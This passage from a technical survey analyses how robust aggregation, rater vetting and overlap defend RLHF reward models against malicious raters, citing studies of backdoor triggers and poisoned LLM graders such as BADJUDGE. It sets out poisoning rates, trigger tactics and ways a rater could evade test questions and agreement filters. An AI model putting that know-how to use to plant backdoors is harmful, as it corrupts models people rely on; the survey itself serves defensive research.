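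An early cut might remove the malicious votes if the reward model has already learned to prefer harmless answers but has not yet learned the trigger, because it would then give those votes a low probability. Mandal and colleagues' procedure starts from a reward model that scores every answer equally, so its first cut is arbitrary and leaves nearly all the malicious votes in place for the first refit. Their preliminary filter is more likely to remove them, because the triggered comparisons are extreme in a direction in which others hardly vary. It could equally remove honest comparisons about a rare disease or in a language that few raters speak. Ni and Lai's weights should similarly limit the first few triggered votes, but the weights rise as the attackers add more comparisons in that direction.

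Attackers can most easily introduce a steady bias on subjects where honest raters are almost evenly split, and a reward model gives each side of such a split a probability of about 50%. Trimming removes the least probable votes first, so it starts with the dissenters on subjects where nearly everyone agrees. If 90% of raters agree on one subject and 51% on another, trimming will discard votes from the 10% minority long before it removes a malicious vote on the second subject.

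Trimming can make matters worse when attackers cast most of the votes on one subject. If they cast 600 of 1,000 votes, the 400 honest votes are the surprising ones. A developer who trims 1% of 100,000 comparisons removes 1,000, which could include all 400. None of these methods uses the raters' identities, which might show that the 600 votes came from a handful of accounts. A developer also needs those identities to take a median across raters.

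### Guessing the number of bad comparisons

Almost every method here needs the developer to supply ε, $K$, $C$ or a penalty that plays the same role. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method discards or discounts honest disagreement.

In the example with eight comparisons, a developer who allowed for two malicious votes would also have dropped the honest rater who chose an answer with one more error. The remaining six votes all favour fewer errors, so θ would have grown to whatever limit the developer had set. Robust DPO behaves similarly. If 70% of honest raters prefer an answer and no labels are wrong, a developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% gets a predicted majority of 83%, and one who assumes 30% gets 100%.

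Yang and colleagues tested what happens when the assumed share of corrupted comparisons is wrong. On the 160,000 clean comparisons, Trim-K with $K$ set to 30% of the data produced a policy 0.018 from the clean policy, and Soft Trim-K produced one 0.007 away. In a second test, with 20% targeted flips, they varied the assumed share from zero to 32%. Without a penalty, removing more comparisons usually did more harm, even when the assumed share was below the true one. On the Anthropic data, the distance rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.098 at 16% and 0.110 at 32%. With the penalty, it stayed between 0.063 and 0.064 at every assumed share.

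They also chose $K$ for each method by testing several values on held-out comparisons. Only 15 of the 36 chosen values were at or above the true share of bad labels, 20%, and without the penalty the usual choice was to trim nothing. The best-performing $K$ is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels are bad, and it is often too low for the proof to apply. This selection also required comparing each policy with one trained on clean labels, which a developer under attack doesn't have.

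## Taking the median across raters instead of pooling their comparisons

Trimming and similar methods treat comparisons as anonymous. A developer who records which rater made each comparison can estimate a separate reward for each rater and then combine the estimates. Suppose five raters judge pairs in which only one answer cites a source, and training estimates how many points a citation is worth to each of them. Four raters get weights of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The fifth is hostile and always votes against the citation, so that rater's estimate falls to the developer's lower limit of −50. The median of the five weights is 1.0, while the mean is −9.16, which would teach the model to avoid citing sources.

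Ordinary RLHF pools raters' comparisons instead of taking a mean or median of their weights, so a rater's influence depends on how many comparisons they make. If all five raters make the same number, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the pool gives a weight of 0.37. The table shows what happens as the honest raters with the lowest weights turn hostile too.

| Hostile raters out of five | Mean of the weights | Pooled comparisons | Median of the weights |
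|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.16 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −19.34 | −0.20 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −29.54 | −0.83 | −50 |

The median withstands two hostile raters, while pooling withstands only one. But at its breakdown point, when half the raters are hostile, the median fails much worse than pooling.

### Strategic and malicious raters

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proposed a median for RLHF to deal with strategic raters rather than malicious ones. A strategic rater has a sincere view of how the model should behave and lies only if lying produces a model closer to that view, whereas a malicious rater wants the model to do harm. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do.

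Suppose the fifth rater mildly dislikes citations and has a true weight of −1. Honest voting gives a mean weight of 0.64, and voting against every citation lowers it to −9.16. With pooled comparisons, the same lie lowers the result from 0.60 to 0.37. The median is 1.0 whether the rater votes honestly or exaggerates, so the rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

Mathematically, a malicious rater is a strategic rater who truly prefers bad answers. A strategyproof method would keep that rater from gaining by exaggerating, but it would still count their vote for bad answers. Strategyproofness also covers only one rater lying at a time, so a group might still gain by lying together.

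### How one rater can outweigh ten

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic rater can ruin Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that estimates each rater's reward and picks the policy with the highest total. The rater does this by exaggerating their preference on a feature that nobody cares about.

To put numbers on their construction, suppose ten raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about astrology. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and zero for everything else. Answer B scores zero for accuracy, 0.10 for astrology, and 0.995 for emoji, which none of the eleven cares about. If everyone votes truthfully, A wins by 9.9 points to 0.1.

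The eleventh rater instead always votes for the answer with more emoji. Raters can't state a weight directly, but the Bradley–Terry model treats perfect consistency as an intense preference, so the estimated weight for emoji rises to the limit, 10 in this example. B now gets 9.95 points and A still gets 9.9, so the method picks B, which has almost no value to anyone. The median weight for emoji is zero because ten of the eleven raters don't care about them, so A wins if the method uses the median.

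The example is a worst case. The lie succeeds because the ten honest raters' weights add up to no more than the limit for one rater. If each had given accuracy a weight of 2, A would have won easily.

Raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater, with a different lie. Suppose two raters both value answer A at 0.5, while the first values B at 0.75 and the second values it at 0.375. MaxMin-RLHF picks A. If the first rater pretends that A is worthless to them, it picks B, which they prefer. Methods that protect people with unusual preferences can therefore reward raters for faking such preferences.

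### The cost of removing every incentive to lie

No method can be fully strategyproof and always come close to the best policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method has a worst case in which

$$\frac{\text{total value of the learned policy}}{\text{total value of the best policy}} \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

The proof turns RLHF into an election in which each possible answer is a candidate and each rater is a voter. Each voter gives 1 point to their favourite answer, just under 1 to their second choice, and almost nothing to the rest. If the RLHF method is strategyproof, so is the election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, if a strategyproof election involves no chance and at least three candidates can win, one voter must be a dictator whose favourite always wins.

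A dictator can make the outcome much worse for everyone else. Suppose the dictator ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. A wins with a total value of about 1, although B's total value was about $k$. Allowing only two fixed candidates to win could avoid a dictator, but all the voters might consider both candidates nearly worthless.

Adding chance doesn't help, because Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof election that uses chance must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds. Suppose 40 raters have 40 different favourites but the same second choice. That second choice is worth nearly 40 in total, but a lottery among the raters picks somebody's favourite, which is worth about 1.

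The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes, since a majority vote between two is strategyproof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a model that chooses between two answers to each query. It proves that voting on each query separately is strategyproof, as is letting a randomly chosen rater decide. Ordinary pooled RLHF approaches voting on each query separately as raters become perfectly consistent, provided that the training queries have the same distribution as the queries the model will face in use. This fits the citation example, in which exaggeration moved the pooled result far less than it moved the mean.

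These rules can still perform badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if a small group cares intensely about something and the majority mildly prefers the opposite, letting a randomly chosen rater decide can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total satisfaction. They then fitted separate preferences for people in four real datasets, including 2,387 raters of language-model answers. The loss was limited in all four because none had that extreme pattern. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a method with a weaker guarantee, which limits how much a group can gain by misreporting but doesn't eliminate the gain.

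### The pessimistic median, step by step

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), which fits a set of reward weights to each rater's comparisons separately. It then builds a confidence set of plausible weights around each estimate, which is wider for features that the rater's comparisons covered less well.

The method next picks one candidate from each rater's set and takes the median of each feature's weight separately (a coordinate-wise median). Repeating this for every possible choice of candidates gives a set of medians. Like Mandal and colleagues' method, it then chooses the policy whose worst score over that set is highest.

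With $n$ comparisons per rater and $d$ features, the most that rater $i$ can gain by lying is proportional to

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if the rater's comparisons say little about some policy that training could produce. The comparisons have to cover every such policy, not just the best one, because a liar might push the model towards any of them. The method is only approximately strategyproof because estimation error can turn a slightly positive median negative. Raters may therefore exaggerate how strongly they like or dislike a feature, to guard against such a reversal. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this kind of exaggeration does not weaken the guarantee for the group.

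If raters vote truthfully, or use whichever strategy is best for them regardless of what others do, the learned policy's average value falls short of the best by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well each rater's comparisons cover the best policy, and takes the value for the worst-covered rater. The first term is the price of using a median when the goal is to maximize the average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation error. It grows with the number of raters, so doubling the team requires four times as many comparisons from each person to keep this term the same, and eight times as many in total. The factor $k$ is probably too pessimistic, because it comes from adding up the errors of all the raters, and a median can't move further than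 the largest single error.

The guarantee relies on restrictive assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of known features. The raters' weights must come from a common distribution without extreme values, so that the median is close to the mean. The model must also be able to set every feature independently of the others, for instance by making answers as long as possible without adding detail, which real features seldom allow.

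The last assumption lets the method avoid the impossibility theorem. If the model can set each feature independently, the best policy sets every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative weight to its minimum. Each feature is then a separate choice between two outcomes, and the sign of the median is the result of a majority vote.

Taking the median of each feature separately can produce a result nobody wants. Suppose a third of raters care only about accuracy, a third only about brevity and a third only about politeness. For each feature, two thirds of the raters have a weight of zero, so the median is zero for all three. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the raters' weights, avoids this. Here it gives each feature a third of the weight its supporters wanted. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*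 (2021) describes it as the point where the raters' pulls balance if each pulls with the same force. The paper also gives an example in which one of three voters can move that point closer to their own target by lying.

### How many malicious raters the median could withstand

The guarantee covers truthful and self-interested raters, so it doesn't establish what share of malicious raters is tolerable. A simple vote count gives a rough figure, which depends on why honest raters disagree.

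If honest raters pick the better answer 70% of the time, pooled comparisons give the wrong result once hostile raters cast 29% of the votes. If the other 30% of honest votes are mistakes that every rater is equally likely to make, estimating each rater's preference separately averages out most of them before the median is taken across raters. The table assumes many raters, all judging the same kind of comparison.

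| Comparisons per rater | Honest raters whose estimate favours the better answer | Hostile raters needed to reverse the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 29% |
| 9 | 90% | 45% |
| 25 | 98% | 49% |

Suppose instead that 30% of honest raters sincerely prefer the other answer. Their estimates will favour it however many comparisons they make, so the threshold stays at 29%. Taking the median corrects for carelessness among honest raters but not for sincere disagreement.

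Each rater also has to make those 9 or 25 comparisons on the subject in question. InstructGPT's 40 contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, or about 825 each. If a subject made up 1% of the prompts, each contractor would have seen only about eight prompts on it.

The median limits the influence of prolific raters. A person who supplies a tenth of all the comparisons would get a tenth of the votes under pooling, but contributes only one estimate to the median.

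The median could also protect against a secret trigger, which trimming does not reliably remove. Honest raters never see the trigger, so a penalty on large weights would keep their estimated weight for it at zero. The median would then be zero as long as fewer than half of the raters were hostile, even if every comparison containing the trigger came from hostile raters. But the developer would have to treat the trigger as a separate feature without knowing what it is. A neural reward model learns its own features, and a trigger may be spread across many of them. The theorem also doesn't guarantee this protection, because $\kappa_i$ becomes very large when a rater has no comparisons that involve the trigger.

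### Capping each contributor's pull

Few raters may have judged any given item, particularly when volunteers choose what to judge. Tournesol, a non-profit website, asks volunteers to compare YouTube videos and uses the results to recommend videos. Its scoring pipeline first assigns voting rights based on contributors' email domains and who vouches for them, which makes fake accounts less useful. It then fits a version of the Bradley–Terry model to each contributor's comparisons. Next, it puts everyone's scores on a common scale, because someone who compared only excellent videos would otherwise give the worst of them a low score. Finally, it combines the scores into one for each video.

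An ordinary median would be a weak defence there. If only one person has scored a video, the median is that person's score. If half of the scores are 0 and half are 10, one more score can move the median to either 0 or 10. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that neither the mean nor the median sufficiently limits how far a single voter can move the result.

Tournesol uses a regularized median, which adds a pull towards zero. If all contributors have equal voting rights and give scores $s_i$, the combined score is the value of $z$ that minimizes

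$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_i |z-s_i|.$$

Each contributor pulls $z$ towards their own score with a force of one, however extreme that score is. The first term pulls $z$ back towards zero with a force of $z/L$. Each added contributor can therefore move the result by at most $L$, so $m$ hostile contributors can move it by at most $mL$, even if nobody else has scored the video.

With $L$ at 0.1, a lone contributor who gives an obscure video a score of 50 raises it only to 0.1. If 100 people agree on a score of 1.0, the video gets the full 1.0, and ten hostile contributors can't change that. The cap also limits honest raters when there are only a few of them. The four honest raters in the first example would produce a weight of only 0.4, and the hostile fifth rater would lower it to 0.3. The tolerance is a number of hostile contributors rather than a share, which is easier for a developer to reason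 about when some items have three ratings and others have thousands.

### A reliable minority and a few trusted ratings

When more than half of the raters are hostile, they can control the median. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) showed in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a manager can still find good items by personally rating a few. The manager wants to pick out the best items, such as the top half, when a share α of the raters is reliable and the rest may collude in any way.

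Ratings from the workers alone are not enough if α is below one half. The hostile workers could imitate the reliable ones but shuffle the items, giving each item the ratings that a different item deserves. Both groups would then look equally consistent, and the ratings would not show which was honest.

But if 20% of the workers are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The manager can rate a few items and trust the group whose ratings agree best with the manager's own. Two workers have seldom rated the same items, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings, assuming that reliable workers follow a shared pattern. It also limits how many items can count as top-rated for each worker, so a spammer who praises half the items gains no extra influence.

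The number of ratings needed doesn't grow with the number of workers or items, as long as the two grow together. If β is the share of items to select and ε is the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, the requirements are roughly

$$\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\ \text{ratings per worker and}\quad \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}\ \text{by the manager.}$$

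If α is 20%, β is one half and ε is 0.2, this comes to about 200 ratings by the manager and 156,000 by each worker, ignoring unknown constants. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the workers' requirement is probably higher than necessary, but that the manager's is close to the minimum. The result shows that a reliable minority can be enough in principle, but no one could assign workers this many ratings in practice.

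It also assumes that workers rate randomly assigned items and that reliable workers make independent errors. Reliable workers' individual ratings can be quite noisy, and matching the manager's judgement 60% of the time is enough. But a worker counts as reliable only if, on average, they rank items much as the manager does, so honest workers who consistently disagree with the manager count as unreliable.

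*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses trusted judgements to correct labels instead of choosing among raters. It estimates from a small set of clean judgements how likely each recorded label is to be wrong, then adjusts the reward model's loss accordingly. The estimate varies with the content of the answer, which is more realistic than assuming one error rate for the whole dataset. The method is designed for ordinary noise in ratings of single answers, such as likes. Its proof requires the two error rates for each answer, good marked as bad and bad marked as good, to add up to less than one. If hostile raters cast 60% of the votes on some subject and always vote the wrong way, both rates are at least 0.6 and the proof no longer applies.

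### What it costs to know who voted

A method that combines raters' estimates gives less weight to honest people with unusual views. If 60% of raters don't care whether travel advice mentions wheelchair access and 40% give it a weight of 2, the mean is 0.8 but the median is zero. The median can't distinguish those 40% from a hostile group of the same size. One remedy is to guarantee every rater a minimum outcome, which Wojtowicz and colleagues tested on the data from 2,387 raters. They found that the loss to everyone else came from a few people whose preferences were hard to satisfy. A hostile rater could pretend to be one of them, much like the rater who manipulated MaxMin-RLHF.

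The developer also has to keep a record of how each person votes, and whoever assigns the work can misuse it. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated this in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, using real judgements of chatbot safety. The simulated organizer used past votes to predict which people would call which kinds of answer unsafe, then chose who judged each answer accordingly. All 104 people gave their honest opinion, each judged three answers, and the numbers of men and women judging each answer stayed the same as before. In one test, the trained model flagged 72.4% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 15.6% when the assignments ignored past votes. In another, the share rose only from zero to 5.0%.

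Methods for excluding bad votes would not help here, because there are none to exclude. In a second experiment, on how dangerous road scenes looked, Liu and colleagues found that the organizer had less influence when a rule that ignores past votes determined some of the assignments. Separate estimates for each rater might reduce that influence further, since who judged which item matters less if everyone has judged enough items of every kind. That again requires many more judgements per person than the three in the chatbot experiment.

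## Hired rating teams and how much one person supplies

Estimating each rater's preferences separately takes many judgements per person. The simplest way to get them is to give a small team a lot of work, but each person then supplies a large share of the data. The early RLHF projects used small teams, and their papers give enough detail to convert poisoning rates into numbers of people.

### How few people supplied the comparisons

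*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that OpenAI kept its InstructGPT team to about 40 contractors because it is easier to stay in close contact with a small group working full-time. If they shared the work equally, each supplied about 2.5% of the comparisons.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the workers who supplied Anthropic's comparisons came from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. When the researchers reviewed their most prolific workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. The work was even more concentrated for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web. Five of its 56 contractors supplied around half of the data, which included example answers as well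 as comparisons.

| Project | Raters | Share supplied by one person | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | 2.5%, if all worked equally | 72.6% between raters |
| Anthropic | about 20 supplied 80% | 4% on average among those 20 | about 63% between raters and researchers |
| WebGPT | 56, of whom 5 supplied half | 10% on average among those 5 | 73% between raters, 74% with researchers |

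Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model with 0.5% of the comparisons but needed 5% for a backdoor to survive PPO. One of 40 equal raters supplies 2.5%, so two working together could reach 5%. A prolific WebGPT contractor would have passed 5% alone. If all raters contribute equally, one person supplies at least 0.5% on a team of 200 or fewer, and at least 5% on a team of 20 or fewer.

A malicious rater who supplies 2.5% of the data needs to corrupt only one in five of their comparisons to corrupt 0.5% of the whole dataset, and can judge the rest honestly.

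Current teams appear to be much larger, although the evidence comes from leaks. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports, citing an internal document, that projects for OpenAI can include more than 10,000 contractors. Cox doesn't say how many of them compare answers or how evenly they share the work. If 10,000 people contributed equally, 50 of them would supply 0.5% of the data and 500 would supply 5%.

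That protection disappears if an attack needs a fixed number of corrupted comparisons instead of a fixed share. WebGPT's comparisons were slow, at about ten minutes each, because raters had to check sources. Even at that pace, one person could produce the 212 comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack in about 35 hours, and the 2,130 in their 5% attack in about nine weeks of full-time work.

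### Three raters on each item

A common safeguard is to have several people judge the same pair and keep the majority's choice. If a share $a$ of the raters is malicious and the company assigns three raters to each item at random, the malicious ones hold a majority on a share

$$3a^2(1-a) + a^3$$

of the items. At $a = 5\%$ this is 0.7%. (The formula assumes a large workforce. On a team of 40 with two malicious members, the figure is 0.4%, and a single malicious member never has a majority.)

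This overstates how much overlap helps, because malicious raters can win without a majority if an honest rater votes with them by mistake. InstructGPT's agreement rate implies that an honest rater picks the better answer about 84% of the time. If their errors are independent, three honest raters choose the worse answer by majority vote on 7% of items. Replacing one of them with a malicious rater raises this to 29%, because the worse answer then wins whenever either of the other two makes a mistake.

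| Malicious share of raters | Items on which they hold a majority of three | Wrong labels with one rater per item | Wrong labels with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 33% | 25% |
| 40% | 35% | 50% | 49% |
| 45% | 43% | 54% | 56% |

With 5% malicious raters, overlap (having three people judge each item instead of one) roughly halves the number of wrong labels, mostly by correcting honest mistakes. The malicious raters still add 3.7 percentage points of wrong labels, compared with 4.2 when one person judges each item. Overlap doesn't change the tipping point of about 40% malicious raters, beyond which it helps the attackers.

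Overlap helps more against a secret trigger. If two randomly chosen colleagues also judge each triggered prompt, the attacker's share of the ratings on those prompts falls from 100% to a third. If both colleagues are honest and honest raters pick the better answer more than 71% of the time, the attacker's choice loses more often than it wins. The reward model would then learn to score the better answer higher even when the trigger is present, though by a smaller margin.

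*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides evidence that the calculation is realistic. On comparisons that several people had judged, taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The calculation predicts 78% if everyone, including the researchers, is equally accurate and errs independently.

Overlap is expensive because assigning three raters to each item means three times the work or a third of the data. OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the InstructGPT comparisons to save money. A developer could use overlap selectively, such as on subjects where a bias would do the most harm, but would have to guess which subjects an attacker cares about.

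Asking a clearer question can also raise the threshold without adding raters. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that raters agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when asked for a single overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. By the vote-counting formula, the malicious share needed to reverse a typical comparison rises from 33% to 38% for helpfulness and 37% for safety.

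### Test questions and agreement filters

Test questions with known answers are meant to catch individual bad raters. For WebGPT, the researchers judged around 100 comparisons themselves, gave the same ones to every contractor and monitored how often the contractors' answers matched their own. They also gave new contractors a paid trial of a few hours and checked the work by hand.

Comparing raters' answers with the researchers' on test questions would quickly expose someone who always votes for the worse answer. Honest WebGPT raters matched the researchers 74% of the time, so a rater who reversed every judgement would match them only 26% of the time. If a rater reverses one judgement in twenty, their expected agreement falls only from 74% to 71.6%, while chance alone can shift a score on 100 questions by more than four percentage points in either direction. Detecting such a small drop with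 reasonable confidence would take about 1,300 test questions per person, or more than 200 hours of work at WebGPT's pace.

An attacker with a narrow goal is even harder to catch. If the target subject makes up 1% of prompts, 100 randomly chosen test questions have a 37% chance of missing it entirely. Even if one question covers it, a single disagreement there would not stand out, because an honest rater is expected to disagree 26 times. A trigger never appears in the test, because only the attacker's own prompts contain it. Test questions therefore limit how often a rater can misbehave in general, but have almost no effect on how much of one subject the rater can corrupt.

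Agreement filters, which exclude raters who often differ from colleagues or researchers, have the same weakness. They also have to allow for wide variation in agreement rates among honest raters. The rater on a team of 40 who corrupts one comparison in five would match researchers about 64% of the time, close to the 65% that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports for its least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons. The same paper found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help.

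High agreement also doesn't show that a company has vetted its raters well. InstructGPT's contractors had passed a screening test that included agreement with researchers, yet they agreed with one another less often (72.6%) than a separate group who hadn't taken the test (77.3%). The two groups may have judged different material, so the gap doesn't show that screening reduced agreement. A malicious rater can also easily pass a one-off test by answering honestly.

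A developer can also check whether a reward model trained on some raters predicts the votes of others. The InstructGPT paper split its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of raters in the group left out. The test was meant to measure how well the models generalized, but it could also expose a group that votes very differently from everyone else, though it would miss a group that differs only on one subject.

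Bai and colleagues checked workers by reading samples of their writing instead of filtering them by agreement. They assumed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers better. They banned a few workers for very poor work. Such a check deters spam, but a malicious rater who writes fluently would pass it and might even be among the workers whom the company kept on.

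### Separating the prompt writer from the rater

Anthropic's workers both wrote the messages and judged the replies, and Rando and Tramèr's attack depends on this arrangement. InstructGPT mostly separated these jobs. Its prompts came largely from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website, and contractors ranked the answers. Contractors also wrote some prompts, but the PPO stage used only customers' prompts. A trigger in a contractor's prompt could have corrupted the reward model, but it would not have appeared in the prompts PPO used to train the language model.

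An attacker could try to get around this by holding both a customer account and a job on the rating team. OpenAI accepted at most 200 prompts per account, or about 0.6% of the 33,000 used for the reward model. It checked for duplicates by looking for prompts with the same long opening, so it would not have caught a trigger at the end. But if the company assigned prompts at random among 40 raters, the attacker would judge only about five of the 200 triggered prompts, a local share of 2.5%, which is far too low to reverse the preference.

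Separation gives no such protection against a steady bias, because users ask about medicines and elections anyway, and the attacker only has to give biased ratings when the subject comes up. It also doesn't prevent attacks on two training stages at once. A member of the InstructGPT rating team could have attempted one, since the team also wrote the SFT examples.

Some of OpenAI's current work keeps the two jobs apart. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, and then rate and criticize several replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Project Lily's workers click on a task in a dashboard and then see the user's prompt. This setup would help an attacker more if workers could choose tasks by subject or decline them after reading the prompt. InstructGPT's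 contractors could skip very unclear prompts. A rater who falsely skipped half of all prompts outside the target subject, while doing the same total amount of work, would nearly double their share of the ratings on that subject.

### What gets past the vetting

Most reported failures of quality control involve people trying to earn money with less effort. They are weak evidence of how many raters are malicious, but they show how much bad work can get through.

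The business magazine *Inc.* obtained internal documents about a project that Scale AI, a data-labeling company, ran for Google. According to Futurism, the project was supposed to employ experts, but contributors flooded it with spam, including gibberish and false information, between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale AI disputed the story, and its spokesperson said the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything (*AI Management*, 2025). Even if those safeguards removed all the spam, a dishonest vote between two well-written answers is much harder to recognize than gibberish.

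Vetting can also wrongly exclude workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* summarizes a *Business Insider* investigation, which found that Scale AI kept project files in public documents that anyone with the link could open. Some listed workers as cheating, and others mentioned workers whom the company had banned by mistake. The files also included training data and rater instructions, and outsiders could edit some of them. Such careless storage could give an outsider the access that the most efficient attacks require and an ordinary rater lacks.

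In September 2026, Cox reported that companies had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for letting AI do their work. One contractor said that many of the thousands of workers had been caught. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI. Mercor says it removes anyone it confirms has broken its ban on using AI this way. Reviewers, who are also contractors, look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use automatic AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or to explain their suspicions, since that would help people avoid detection. Wording and punctuation can help reviewers assess written critiques, but not a bare vote for answer A.

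AI use also makes raters less independent. Suppose a tenth of the raters ask the same chatbot which answer is better and copy its choice. Their votes then share the chatbot's errors. With three raters per item, they form a majority on about 3% of items, as a coordinated group of the same size would, even if none of them intends harm.

Companies can't always be sure how many people they employ, either. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in verified accounts on rating platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier. Buyers in low-income countries want accounts registered in Europe or North America because those accounts pay more. One man told the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and another claimed to get ten new ones a day. These claims may be false, since the reporters paid one seller $100 for an account and never received it. Outlier says that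 every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

If one person controlled 40 accounts in a workforce of 1,000, that person would hold 4% of the accounts. Two of the three supposedly independent raters on an item could then be the same person, and methods that take a median across raters would count that person 40 times. Both safeguards therefore depend on reliable identity checks.

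A contractor who has trained models for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. If the sabotage is untargeted, one saboteur among 300 equal raters does have little effect. They supply 0.33% of the votes and, by always choosing the worse answer, would reduce an honest majority of 70% to 69.8%. The contractor's account shows that such a rater can keep finding work, but not how common sabotage is.

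### When one grader is the whole pool

Developers increasingly use language models to grade answers, which can leave a single rater at the final stage. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a WIRED report on GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google. According to internal documents, GlobalLogic seemed to be using human raters to train a system that could rate answers automatically and replace the raters. Any malicious raters might supply only a small share of the grader's training data, but the grader then produces all the final ratings.

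In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how little data it takes to corrupt such a grader. In their main experiments, they trained Mistral 7B on 100,000 examples to score answers from 1 to 5. In some examples, they inserted a trigger and changed the score to the maximum. They also trained the attacker's model, based on Llama 3 8B, to include the trigger in everything it wrote, then had the grader score that model's answers to 80 questions.

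Tong and colleagues tripled the score that a grader model gave an attacker's model by poisoning 1% of the grader's training data with a one-token trigger. When the grader chose between two models' answers, the same share of poison made it pick the attacker's model 76.4% of the time. The effect depended on the attacker's access. An attacker who could only post text on websites, and needed someone else to collect it and score it highly, raised their score by 20%. One with full control over which examples to poison raised it from 1.5 to 4.9. They treat a malicious annotator as falling between these two, with control over the text and the score but not over which examples end up in the training set. Poisoning 10% of the data for a model that screens for toxic text made it pass more than 80% of toxic prompts.

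These graders only ranked finished models, so the experiments don't show what happens when a corrupted grader supplies the reward during training. The choice of trigger would probably matter, because PPO can reinforce only what the language model already writes. A model might never write a rare trigger word, but Tong and colleagues also tested triggers based on sentence structure and style, which a model could produce by accident and then learn to produce all the time.

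Merging the parameters of two graders reduced the attack's success almost to zero without making the grader less accurate. But merging removed less than a third of the effect in the attack triggered by angry messages, so it may not work as well on every backdoor. Taking the majority vote of several separate graders would restore some of the protection of a larger pool. For their votes to be independent, the graders would need independent training data, because graders trained on the same raters' comparisons could all have the same backdoor.

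### Rewards that need no ratings

For some tasks, a program can check the answer by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical result with a known solution. These tasks then need no preference labels, but training can still be poisoned in other ways, and some of the raters' influence passes to the people who write the tests and solutions.

Someone who writes a faulty test affects every answer the model gives to that problem, and no colleague's vote offsets the error. If 1,000 people write equal numbers of problems, each controls only 0.1% of the total but has a local share of 100% on their own problems. Their work is much easier to check than a preference, though, because a second person can solve the problem independently and see whether the answers match.

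That check is weaker for advertising copy or financial analysis, where there is no single right answer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed grading criteria for such work. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. On one project, several hundred people each wrote sample questions, an ideal answer to each, and criteria for judging other answers. Reviewers then checked the results.

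A malicious contributor to such a project would control the prompt, the model answer and the grading standard. If the developer used all three in training, one person could corrupt both the SFT data and the reward for the same subject. Each contributor would still supply only a fraction of a percent of the dataset, so the quality of that second review would matter more than the size of the workforce.

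## Ratings and votes from the public

A company that hires raters can check their identity and test them first. Developers also learn from members of the public, who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot or vote between two answers on a website. There are so many of these raters that each supplies a tiny share of the data, but nobody has vetted them, and one person can open many accounts. In 2026, organised groups set out to corrupt training data, or "poison AI", although they target the web text that developers collect and not ratings.

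### When honest users reward flattery

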